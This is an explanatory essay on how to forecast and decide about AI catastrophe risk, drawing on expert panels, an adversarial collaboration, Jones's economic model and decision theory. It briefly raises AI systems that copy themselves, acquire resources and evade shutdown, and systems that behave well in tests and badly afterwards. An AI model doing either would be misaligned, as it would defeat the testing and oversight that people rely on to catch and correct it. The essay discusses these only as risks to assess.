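Many real disagreements contain both noise and rival models, so it makes sense to average within each theory first and then mix across theories. The three *AI 2027* authors' median dates average to about 2033. Someone who gives their general theory a 40% chance could reason that it contributes about 20 percentage points (half of 40%) to her probability of strong AGI by 2033. The normal-technology theory contributes almost nothing, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed.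 Any weight she gives other theories may add a little more.

Even this calculation is slightly unfair to *AI 2027*. Its dates presumably already allow for some doubt about its theory, so if the theory is right, strong AGI should come somewhat earlier than 2033. Discounting the dates again by 60% counts part of that doubt twice. To avoid this, she would need the date *AI 2027* would give for strong AGI assuming its theory is correct.

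## What does nuance add to splitting the difference?

Someone who doesn't want to side with either extreme may say, "AI could bring enormous benefits, but the risks are serious and a lot depends on how society responds." Hardly anyone would disagree, and nothing that happens over the next century could prove this answer wrong. Someone else might put the chance of catastrophe at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. People would probably call both answers nuanced, but the second specifies how much the chance of catastrophe depends on the speed of AI progress.

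In *Fuck Nuance* (2017), the sociologist Kieran Healy attacks hedging of this kind in his own field, arguing that demands for nuance get in the way of the abstraction that good theory needs. In a draft quoted in a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post, also titled *Fuck Nuance* (2015), he describes theorists who respond to a hard problem by asking "But isn't it more complicated than that?" when they should commit to a claim that might be wrong. Healy calls adding nuance in this way a "holding maneuver", something people do when they don't yet have an interesting answer.

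As the education blog post *Beware the nuance trap* (2017) points out, Healy objects to the habit of adding a new dimension to a theory without any strong means of specifying how it relates to what was there before. He doesn't object to all detail. He was writing about sociology, but his criticism also applies to a good deal of commentary on AI. Conditional forecasts largely avoid this problem because the rules of probability determine how each added scenario affects the total.

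### Two probabilities and a weight

In May and June 2026, LEAP, the standing expert panel, forecast the risk of a global catastrophe caused by AI. "Catastrophe" here means that over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The panel answered separately for slow progress up to 2030, with AI as a capable assistant to human workers, and for rapid progress, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

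| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To turn the bottom row into one probability, a reader needs her own probability of rapid progress. If exactly one of the two scenarios must happen, then

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid).

This is the law of total probability, which has the same form as a linear pool with scenarios in place of experts. A reader who gives rapid progress a 20% chance gets 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%, while one who gives it 60% gets 6.8%.

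Anyone who accepts both conditional forecasts must have an overall estimate between 2% and 10%, whatever she believes about the speed of progress. The hypothetical optimist's 1% and pessimist's 60% are both outside that range, so disagreement about speed alone couldn't explain the gap. The optimist and pessimist would have to disagree about how dangerous AI is at a given speed.

The calculation leaves out intermediate progress, which many people would consider the most likely case. Suppose a reader gives slow progress 30%, intermediate progress 45% and rapid progress 25%, and thinks the risk in the intermediate case is 4%. Her total risk is 4.9%. It would be 4.0% if she counted the intermediate case as slow and 7.6% if she counted it as rapid. She can't use LEAP's earlier figures for the three speeds as her weights, because they are predicted shares of the panel's votes.

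The calculation also treats the panel's medians as if one person held them all. Suppose three experts see no risk from slow progress. They put the chance of rapid progress at 90, 50 and 5%, and the risk if it happens at 2, 10 and 40% respectively. Their overall risk estimates are then 1.8, 5 and 2%, with a median of 2%. Multiplying the median chance of rapid progress (50%) by the median risk (10%) gives 5%. The results differ because the experts who most expect rapid progress think it least risky. An organiser who has every expert's answers should calculate each person's overall risk estimate before combining them.

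### Drawing a scenario tree

A scenario tree repeats this step, splitting each scenario by what might happen next. LEAP's experts suggested a natural second split, by whether policy and society adapt in time. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

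The tree below keeps the panel's 2% and 10%. All the other numbers are invented, including a 40% chance of rapid progress.

| Progress | Response by governments | Probability of the branch | Risk in that branch | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | Strong | 40% × 50% = 20% | 4% | 0.80% |
| Rapid | Weak | 40% × 50% = 20% | 16% | 3.20% |
| Slow | Strong | 60% × 75% = 45% | 1% | 0.45% |
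| Slow | Weak | 60% × 25% = 15% | 5% | 0.75% |

The total is 5.2%, the same as the two-scenario formula gives for a 40% chance of rapid progress, but splitting the scenarios shows where the risk comes from. Rapid progress with a weak response accounts for more than three-fifths of the risk, though its probability is only a fifth. The split also lets a specialist in regulation dispute the 50% chance of a weak response without claiming expertise in AI.

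A conditional forecast states what a forecaster would believe if she learned that something had happened, not what would happen if someone caused it. So the tree doesn't show that a stronger response would cut the risk from 16% to 4%. If a government passes strict rules for AI, the rules may reduce the danger, but their passage may also be a sign that AI has become alarming. A forecaster could sensibly raise her estimate of the risk on hearing the news and still support the rules. For the same reason, the eight-point difference between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios isn't an estimate of what deliberately slowing AI would achieve.

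### A search for the crux

Two people who write out their conditional forecasts can look for a crux, a question whose answer would bring them closer together. The most thorough attempt to find one for AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's project with eleven concerned and eleven sceptical participants, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online and met in pairs for video calls, usually with a moderator, where each had to summarise the other's view. They and the organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for about an hour's work each. Every participant estimated how likely each event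 was and what they would estimate the long-term risk to be if it happened.

The long-term question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants, though the fall was mainly for reasons other than the sceptics' influence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited how policymakers and the public had begun to respond to AI that spring.

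Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments well. Scholars who try this kind of exercise on other subjects often keep their original views too. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* sorted participants' accounts of whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

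The best crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. The institute illustrates its effect with a typical pair, whom it calls Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (concerned):

| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
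| At the time of the study | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought a positive finding was 15% likely, and Yael 31.5%. The institute combined these into 22.2% using the geometric mean of odds. It reports that once the answer is known, the expected gap is 21.48 points, or 5.35% smaller. The 5.35% comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement, and weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7 points. Even the best question would therefore leave about 95% of the disagreement unresolved.

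Even that small reduction depends on whose probability one uses. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points, because he thinks Yael will probably have to lower her estimate. With Yael's 31.5%, it stays at 22.7, because she can't expect her own estimate to fall on average. If she did, she should lower it now. A positive finding would raise both estimates, Yael's by far more, so the pair wouldn't meet in the middle.

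A low starting forecast limits how much any crux can be expected to change it. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently think she has more than a 10% chance of later moving to 1% or higher, because that alone would put the average of her possible future estimates above 0.1%. The participants may also have missed better questions. They made their forecasts in spring 2023, so people with the same general outlook might give quite different numbers today.

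Some popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. Whether the US economy would average at least 4% growth from 2023 to 2030 made no difference to the median participant in either group. Ten participants said they would be more worried about catastrophe if world output grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, eight said they would be less worried, and four said neither. Some would see such growth as a sign that people can control very powerful AI, while others would see it as a sign that dangerous AI is near.

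Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group would move a lot if well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. The typical sceptic wouldn't move at all, so the expected effect of this question is to widen the gap for the typical pair by about 10%. *Why They Disagree*, a study of podcast debates about AI, sorts the premises of such disputes into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Forecasting questions can test factual premises and some causal ones. They are little help if two people mean different things by "catastrophe" or put different values on the same future.

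### The same dispute over a thousand years

The two groups were closer on whether AI would ever do great harm than on whether it would do so this century. They estimated the chance, in each of three periods, that AI would cause at least one severe outcome, such as extinction, a halving of the population, or average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When a severe outcome happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
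|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not before 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group's chance of a severe outcome is therefore 40% and the sceptics' is 30%. (The sceptics' column adds up to nearly 110% because its medians come from different people.)

This apparent agreement comes from a broader definition of harm and a longer time horizon. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics'. For any severe outcome by 2100, it was less than five times as high, although the gap grew from 20 to 27 percentage points. The longer horizon reduces the gap to 10 points because the sceptics expect most of the harm after 2100. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work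 by 2100, but the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

Averaging 20% and 0.12% gives about 10%, but a government that hears only "10% by 2100" won't learn that even the sceptics see a substantial danger, mostly for later generations. The thousand-year numbers deserve little trust as forecasts, though, because nobody has a record of predicting events that far ahead. The groups' thousand-year estimates may be close partly because people fall back on moderate-sounding figures when they have almost no evidence.

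### Lists that add up to more than 100%

Breaking a question into parts can distort the answer as well as clarify it. In an experiment in Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), students judged the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause at 58%. When the researchers replaced "natural causes" with heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the estimates for the three totaled 73%. Splitting unnatural causes in the same way raised the estimate from 32% to 53%. The estimates for the two detailed lists therefore added up to 126% of all deaths.

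Listing AI catastrophes separately can easily raise a forecaster's estimate of the total risk. If she considers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, AI-run wars and a loss of control one at a time, each may seem a little more plausible than when she thought only of "catastrophe". She may have started with 20% for catastrophe overall, but if she gives the four scenarios 10, 8, 7 and 15%, they sum to 40%. The sum could also count some futures twice, for instance if an AI system that escapes control starts a pandemic. She can check her estimates by making the scenarios mutually exclusive, adding "none of these", and seeing whether the probabilities sum to 100%. If they don't, rescaling them will correct the total, but it won't show which ones were too high.

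Vivid detail can also make a forecast seem more probable than it is. In a 1982 study reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the longer story. The longer story can't be more probable, because it includes the suspension. But the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

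Some participants in the institute's project who were concerned about AI thought the lack of a concrete story in which everybody dies was one of the sceptics' better arguments. Supplying one would make the danger easier to imagine, but the story would be less probable than the general claim it illustrates. One participant, whose estimate was about 60%, said she was making no strong claim about a specific path. That is consistent, but it leaves others with less to check. A scenario such as *AI 2027* helps people see whether a story is coherent and which early signs to look for. Its details shouldn't raise anyone's probability unless they reveal a mechanism that person hadn't thought of.

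### Long chains that come out too low

Long chains of steps tend to push estimates down. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance, the combined probability is 11%. At 90% per step it is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. Because people hesitate to call anything 95% likely, a forecaster can reach a low total by dividing a story into enough steps.

The journalist Nate Silver used this method in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and suggested that a 50% chance at each would give him about a 2% chance overall. Trump won. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method had an obvious weakness. A candidate who has survived three stages has shown strengths that will help him with the fourth, so his chance at each later stage should go up. The rule is to multiply

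P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B),

and it is easy to forget the "if" and judge each step as it looks today. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, whose probabilities ought to be added.

Sceptics in the institute's project often argued that extinction needs many unlikely things to go wrong. Some concerned participants argued the reverse, that survival needs many things to go right. Both framings are legitimate, but they can produce very different estimates. If one forecaster lists ten steps needed for disaster, another lists ten needed for safety, and both multiply the steps together at 80% each, the first will put the risk at 11% and the second at 89%. A forecaster who does the calculation both ways will see how much of her answer comes from the framing.

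Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* argued over how much to trust long arguments. One commenter suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, and so needs more steps than someone who can point to precedent. Another agreed that this probably explains why the concerned group's arguments are longer, but replied that it doesn't make them more reliable. This second commenter thought that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned group's failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records strongly suggests theirs is wrong too. However, a lack of precedent is weak evidence about machines that have never existed.

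### What uncertainty does to a product

Even a sound chain of steps can mislead if the forecaster multiplies one best guess per step and ignores how uncertain each guess is. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord illustrate this with a simplified example about extraterrestrial life in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). Intelligent life arises around a star only if nine conditions hold, and the probability of each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20%. Multiplying nine best guesses of 10% gives one chance in a billion per star, or about 100 inhabited systems in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. An empty galaxy then looks practically impossible. But when the calculation includes the whole range for each condition, about 21% of simulated galaxies are empty, because a few very low values among the nine can be enough to leave a galaxy without intelligent life.

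Froolow applied the idea to AI in *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022), using a chain of steps from a report by Joseph Carlsmith and estimates from a survey. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is much lower than the average estimate suggests.

A small example shows what he had in mind. Suppose catastrophe requires three steps, and for each step a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Her average for each is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. If the steps are unrelated, these are the possibilities:

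| Steps with a high chance | Probability of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| Two | 37.5% | 8.1% |
| One | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| None | 12.5% | 0.1% |

The risk is 8.1% or less in seven cases out of eight, and the geometric mean of the possible risks is 2.7%. The single figure of 12.5% matches none of the four possible risks.

Critics of Froolow's method replied that 12.5% is still her probability of catastrophe. The probability-weighted average of the cases is exactly 12.5%, which she should use to price a bet or an insurance policy. The typical case matters less because most of the danger comes from the rare case where all three steps are likely, and reporting 2.7% would hide that case.

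The critics are right about a single yes-or-no event, but the galaxy is different because the same unknown chances apply to billions of stars. Suppose 100 separate civilisations all faced the risk in the table. If each had a known 12.5% risk, the chance that all would survive is under two in a million. If the same one of the four cases applies to every civilisation, but nobody knows which, that chance is about 26%. The chance that one particular civilisation survives is 87.5% either way.

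Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer for a single event when the steps are linked. If the three chances in the example are either all high or all low, perhaps because they all depend on how hard AI is to control, the risk is either 72.9% or 0.1%. The average risk is then 36.5%, nearly three times the product of the separate averages. A simulation that draws each step separately from a pool of survey answers, as Froolow's main one did, ignores any such link. The forecaster can preserve it by putting the shared cause at the top of her tree and estimating every later step twice, once for a world where AI is hard to control and once for a world where it is easy.

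## How should a decision use a two-peaked forecast?

A forecaster might put the risk of catastrophe at 73% if AI is hard to control and 0.1% if it is easy. She has to choose one course of action without knowing which is true. A cautious choice between the extremes may be the best option or the worst, depending on how well it works in each case.

### Ten miners and two shafts

A well-known puzzle, which goes back to the philosophers Donald Regan and Derek Parfit, shows how a middle course can win. In Kolodny and MacFarlane's version from 2010, which *The miners paradox* reproduces, ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and flood water is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, everybody lives, and if they block the wrong one, everybody drowns. If they block neither, the water spreads across both shafts and drowns only the miner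 who is lowest down. Suppose the rescuers think the two shafts are equally likely:

| Action | Survivors if the miners are in A | Survivors if they are in B | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers should block neither shaft, even though they know some other action would save more people. Blocking a shaft would be the better choice only if they were more than 90% sure where the miners were.

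*The Miner Puzzle* (Pruss, 2011) lists the claims that create the puzzle. If the miners are in A, we should block A, and if they are in B, we should block B. They are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that we should block one of the shafts, yet plainly we shouldn't. Some philosophers respond by giving up modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". A less drastic response is that "should" has two meanings here. The first two claims are about what would be best given the facts, while the decision depends on what the rescuers know.

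The rescuers' forecast has two peaks and nothing in between, since nobody thinks five miners are in each shaft. Their compromise is good because it works nearly as well as the ideal action whichever shaft the miners are in, and they can choose it without expecting an outcome in between.

### Half a flood wall

A region that expects either floods or droughts has a similar choice. Hill's talk slides, *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2016), give flood defences a value of 100 if floods come and 0 if droughts come, and the reverse for drought defences. Suppose the region can afford one complete project or half of each. Most floods would pour over a half-height wall, and a half-size reservoir would run dry, so the mixed plan is worth only 10 in either case. If floods and droughts are equally likely, each complete project has an expected value of 50, so even choosing between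 them by coin toss would be better than splitting the money.

The same rule covers both examples. Suppose each extreme action gains the full benefit in one world and none in the other, while the middle action gains a share m of that benefit in both. The middle action has the highest expected value only if m exceeds the probability of the likelier world. For the miners m is 90%, and for the half-built defences it is 10%.

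Some AI policies may be closer to the flood wall. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that compromise between the two main views of AI is "unlikely to work". Restricting who can build powerful AI might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate the market in a few firms. Encouraging open models would spread power more widely, but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. A compromise such as a licensing scheme might drive out small companies and still be too weak to stop a determined rival from building something dangerous. Compromise works better for research budgets, as they accept, because half the money can still pay for useful studies of each kind of risk.

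### Planning for the average future

The standard way to compare actions is to calculate their expected utility. For each action, the decision maker multiplies the value of every possible outcome by the probability that the action would lead to it, and adds up the results. She uses the whole forecast, so she doesn't have to choose a single future to plan for.

The averaged forecast of the invented optimist and pessimist has a mean score of 0.125, a median of "neutral" and a 30.5% chance of the worst outcome. Suppose a safety programme would lower the score by 0.2 points whatever happened, but would turn half of the worst outcomes into neutral ones, a gain of 2 points each. Someone who plans for a neutral future will reject the programme, because in that future it only lowers the score. Over the whole forecast, it gains an average of 15.25% × 2 = 0.305 points, which is more than the 0.2 points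 lost, so it is worth having. If another forecast had the same mean and median but only a 1% chance of the worst outcome, the programme would gain 0.01 points and not be worth having.

A mean is enough when the payoff rises in proportion to the outcome, as it does for an investor who buys one share during a takeover. It isn't enough for an insurer. The company can use the average loss from hurricanes to estimate roughly what it will pay out over many years, but the British regulator requires insurers to hold enough capital to fail no more than once in 200 years. That amount depends on the worst losses, and *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) notes that usable records of how often hurricanes strike cover at most 120 years. The insurer therefore has the least data on the part of the forecast that matters most to it, and the same is true of forecasts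 about AI.

### How much extinction risk is a boom worth?

The upper peak matters too, because if advanced AI could bring extraordinary wealth, a society might reasonably accept some risk to get it. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a simple economic model to examine how much risk would be worth accepting.

In the model, a society can use advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by g, which Jones sets at 10%, and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). One more year brings a gain of g, as a share of a year's consumption, and an expected loss of δ × v, where v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. The society should therefore continue until

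v = g / δ.

In the United States today v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a typical person consumes around $40,000 a year. It rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and less use for extra money. How quickly it rises depends on a number that economists call γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. These are the best choices when δ is 1% a year:

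| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If δ is 2%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so the society shouldn't use the AI at all, whatever γ is. Jones says he made up both risk figures, but they show that with γ at 1, a small change in the annual risk can move the best choice from forty years of AI to none.

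Jones also considers an all-or-nothing version, in which society faces the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking, first for growth of 10% a year and then for a "singularity" that makes consumption infinite immediately. In the last two columns, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
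|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies very little risk, because well-being has an upper limit. On a scale where death is 0, an average American's life today scores 6, and the same life with infinite consumption scores 7. If life would otherwise stay at 6, the gamble is worthwhile only when the chance of death is below 1/7, or about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring part of the same gain without the gamble, which lowers the cutoff to 7.1%. When γ is 1 or less, well-being has no upper limit, and any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

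Longer lives change the answer because they don't run into diminishing returns the way extra consumption does. Caring more about the future widens the difference. With γ at 2, a much lower discount rate lowers the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1% without the health benefits, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% with them.

The description of utopia can therefore matter as much as its probability. In the December 2024 survey, AI researchers gave a median risk of 10% and a mean risk of 18.3% for extinction or severe disempowerment. If we treat those answers as estimates of Jones's one-time risk, and γ is 2, then with either figure the risk is too high to accept for AI that only makes people richer, but low enough to accept for AI that also doubles their lifespans.

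However, the model probably makes the gamble look too attractive, because it treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think the risk of extinction is worse.

### Deciding without merging the experts

All these calculations need a single probability per outcome. Someone who doesn't trust any way of merging the experts' forecasts can instead keep a set of probabilities for each outcome, one from each expert or credible model.

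Hill (2019), in a paper also called *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, illustrates the appeal of this with two urns of black and white balls. You have seen a million draws from one urn, half of them black, and you know nothing about the other. If your credence in drawing black is 50% for both, the same bet has the same expected utility on either urn. Many people would still rather bet on the familiar urn, and Hill thinks this is reasonable. A set of probabilities can represent the difference, for instance 50% for the familiar urn and anything from 25% to 75% for the other.

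One way to decide with a set of probabilities is to prefer an action only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set. This test often fails to settle the choice. Suppose a safety rule is worth adopting only if the chance of disaster is above 2%. Adopting it has the higher expected utility at the pessimist's 60% but the lower at the optimist's 1%, so the test favours neither adopting nor rejecting it, and whatever would have happened by default goes ahead.

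Another method, maximin expected utility, always gives an answer. She works out each action's expected utility under every probability in the set and chooses the action with the highest minimum. By this method, a one-dollar bet on black is worth 50 cents with the familiar urn and 25 cents with the other. Critics usually complain that the method is too cautious. With the optimist and pessimist in the set, she would adopt the safety rule because of the pessimist's 60%, and adding fifty more optimists would not change her choice.

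Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* raises a different problem. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems natural to put the chance that the next object is toothpaste somewhere between 10% and 80%. Suppose someone offers you a bet that loses $10 if the next object is toothpaste and wins $15 if it isn't, followed by a second bet with the results reversed. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But the lowest expected value of the first bet is −$5, and that of the second is −$7.50, so a person who judges each bet separately by maximin will refuse both. She can avoid this by planning for the two bets together, but real decisions often arrive one at a time.

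Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, suggests using a wider set of probabilities when the stakes are larger, because a person must then be more confident in a probability judgement before relying on it. The person starts with a narrow set, or even a single probability, and surrounds it with wider sets that she is more confident contain a good estimate. She can use the narrow set when a few dollars are at stake but should use a wide one when billions are. This reduces the excessive caution of maximin. It also deals with Elga's bets when the stakes are low enough for her to use a single probability, because at least one of the bets then has a positive expected value.

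Roussos, Bradley and Frigg apply the idea to hurricane insurance, where the models rest on rival theories. Some assume that the Atlantic will at some point return to a quieter phase. Others attribute the quiet 1970s and 1980s mainly to volcanic particles in the air, and expect no such return. In a simplified example, ten models put the annual chance of a hurricane striking Fort Lauderdale between 0.61% and 0.92%. An insurer offers a single policy that pays $100,000 if one does. The lowest sensible premium is $5,000 for the cost of holding capital, plus the expected payout:

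| Probability used | Value | Lowest premium |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of all ten models | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Worst of the five best-scoring models | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| Worst of the nine best-scoring models | 0.91% | $5,910 |
| The average, doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 |

The last row shows what some underwriters do when they distrust the average. Roussos and colleagues recommend the second row for an insurer with moderately high stakes, and the third would suit a decision with very high stakes. Using either row adds some protection against a faulty average and costs much less than doubling the average.

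The main objection is that somebody still has to choose the sets. Bradley observes in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* that most theories of this kind take the size of the set as given, although a decision maker needs to work it out. Hurricane forecasters can at least score their models against past storms. If nobody can identify a best model or another defensible centre, Roussos and colleagues recommend using the full range of the models' answers. Forecasts of AI catastrophe seem to be in that position, and the stakes are extremely high. For the largest decisions about AI, the method is therefore close to ordinary maximin. It is more useful for smaller ones, such as how much to spend on testing next year's systems.

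### Resilience instead of probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely on probabilities of catastrophe as little as possible. They point out that a policy's effects are also uncertain and that a rule meant to reduce the danger might increase it. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Their essay lists many measures that should help whichever view of AI is right, including early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

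Kapoor and Narayanan develop the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026. They estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting access can gain only a few months. They would rather use that time to help schools, hospitals and power grids find the security flaws in their software. Programs that find such flaws far faster than people do have been free for years, and defenders made them a routine protection. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline in the early days of the internet, and that governments have invested too little in resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies.

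Critics can reply that resilience may come too late. The internet recovered from its worst attacks because people were still there to repair it, but nobody would be able to repair the damage from a sudden and irreversible AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this difficulty in an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, writing that by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk exists, "it may be too late".

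The reply doesn't defeat every kind of resilience, because some measures work before any harm occurs. For example, checking orders for synthetic DNA could stop an attacker from obtaining a pathogen. The reply is strongest when the fear is that people will lose control of an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect warnings in this case, because an organisation would test a system on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones, and a dangerous system would fail those tests. Testing would not help if the system behaved well in tests and badly afterwards. They regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct, whereas people who fear superintelligence think a capable enough system would escape detection. How far a government can rely on resilience depends largely on whether developers can detect this deception.

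Governments also cannot avoid probabilities altogether. They don't need them to justify a measure that helps in both worlds, but Narayanan and Kapoor also favour open models and competition between developers, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. If losing control of a superintelligence would do far more harm than these policies do good, a government that adopts them is relying on that loss of control being unlikely.

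### Waiting for better evidence

In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain, the asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. They think research could similarly show whether there is a real risk of AI turning catastrophically against its users' intentions. If they are right, it may be better to delay a decision until the evidence shows which peak is correct.

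The miners and the flood wall show how much such evidence can be worth. If the rescuers could find out where the miners are, they would save ten people instead of nine. If the region could find out whether to expect floods or droughts, the expected value of its defences would rise from 50 to 100. Information is worth far more to the region than to the rescuers because the region has no good middle option.

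Information also has to arrive before an irreversible step. Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a powerful AI system that has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 100, and a 10% chance of causing permanent harm of 400. Testing it for a year would reduce the benefit to 90. Assume the tests never reject a safe system.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never allow the system | 0 |
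| Allow it now | 50 |
| Wait, learn nothing and allow it | 41 |
| Wait for tests that would catch half of dangerous systems | 61 |
| Wait for tests that would catch every dangerous system | 81 |

Allowing the system now looks like a good gamble, but waiting for the tests is better if they would catch more than about 23% of dangerous systems. If they would catch fewer, the delay would do more harm than good.

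Evidence has no value for a decision that it can't change. Blake and Yael are the typical sceptic and the typical concerned participant in the search for a crux. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities in their best crux, Yael's risk estimate would rise from 22.9% to 30.5%, but Blake's 0.2% would barely move. Suppose they both applied Jones's 29.0% cutoff for AI that brings rapid growth and longer lives. The finding would turn Yael against going ahead but leave Blake in favour. With the 4.9% cutoff for growth alone, it would change neither decision. Narayanan and Kapoor hope to supply more useful evidence. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they plan to turn the Holistic Agent Leaderboard project into an early-warning system for when AI agents cross thresholds of ability that could transform the real world.

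Until the evidence arrives, a reversible choice has an extra advantage over an irreversible one. A company that offers a model through its own website can withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. This is a reason to delay the riskiest open releases, even for someone who expects them to turn out well. Restrictions can also be hard to reverse if they leave a few firms powerful enough to block any later change.

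Delay can make sense in economic models too. Jones cites Acemoglu and Lensman, who find that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if some of its harms are irreversible. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post, adds pauses to Jones's model. The August 2025 version, which corrects a coding error, shows that a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

In Jones's scenario with longer lives, AI cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, so an extra 0.5% of the population would die in each year that a pause delays it. If we count only people alive today and ignore the lost growth, a one-year pause is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Someone who also cares about future generations should accept a pause for a smaller reduction.
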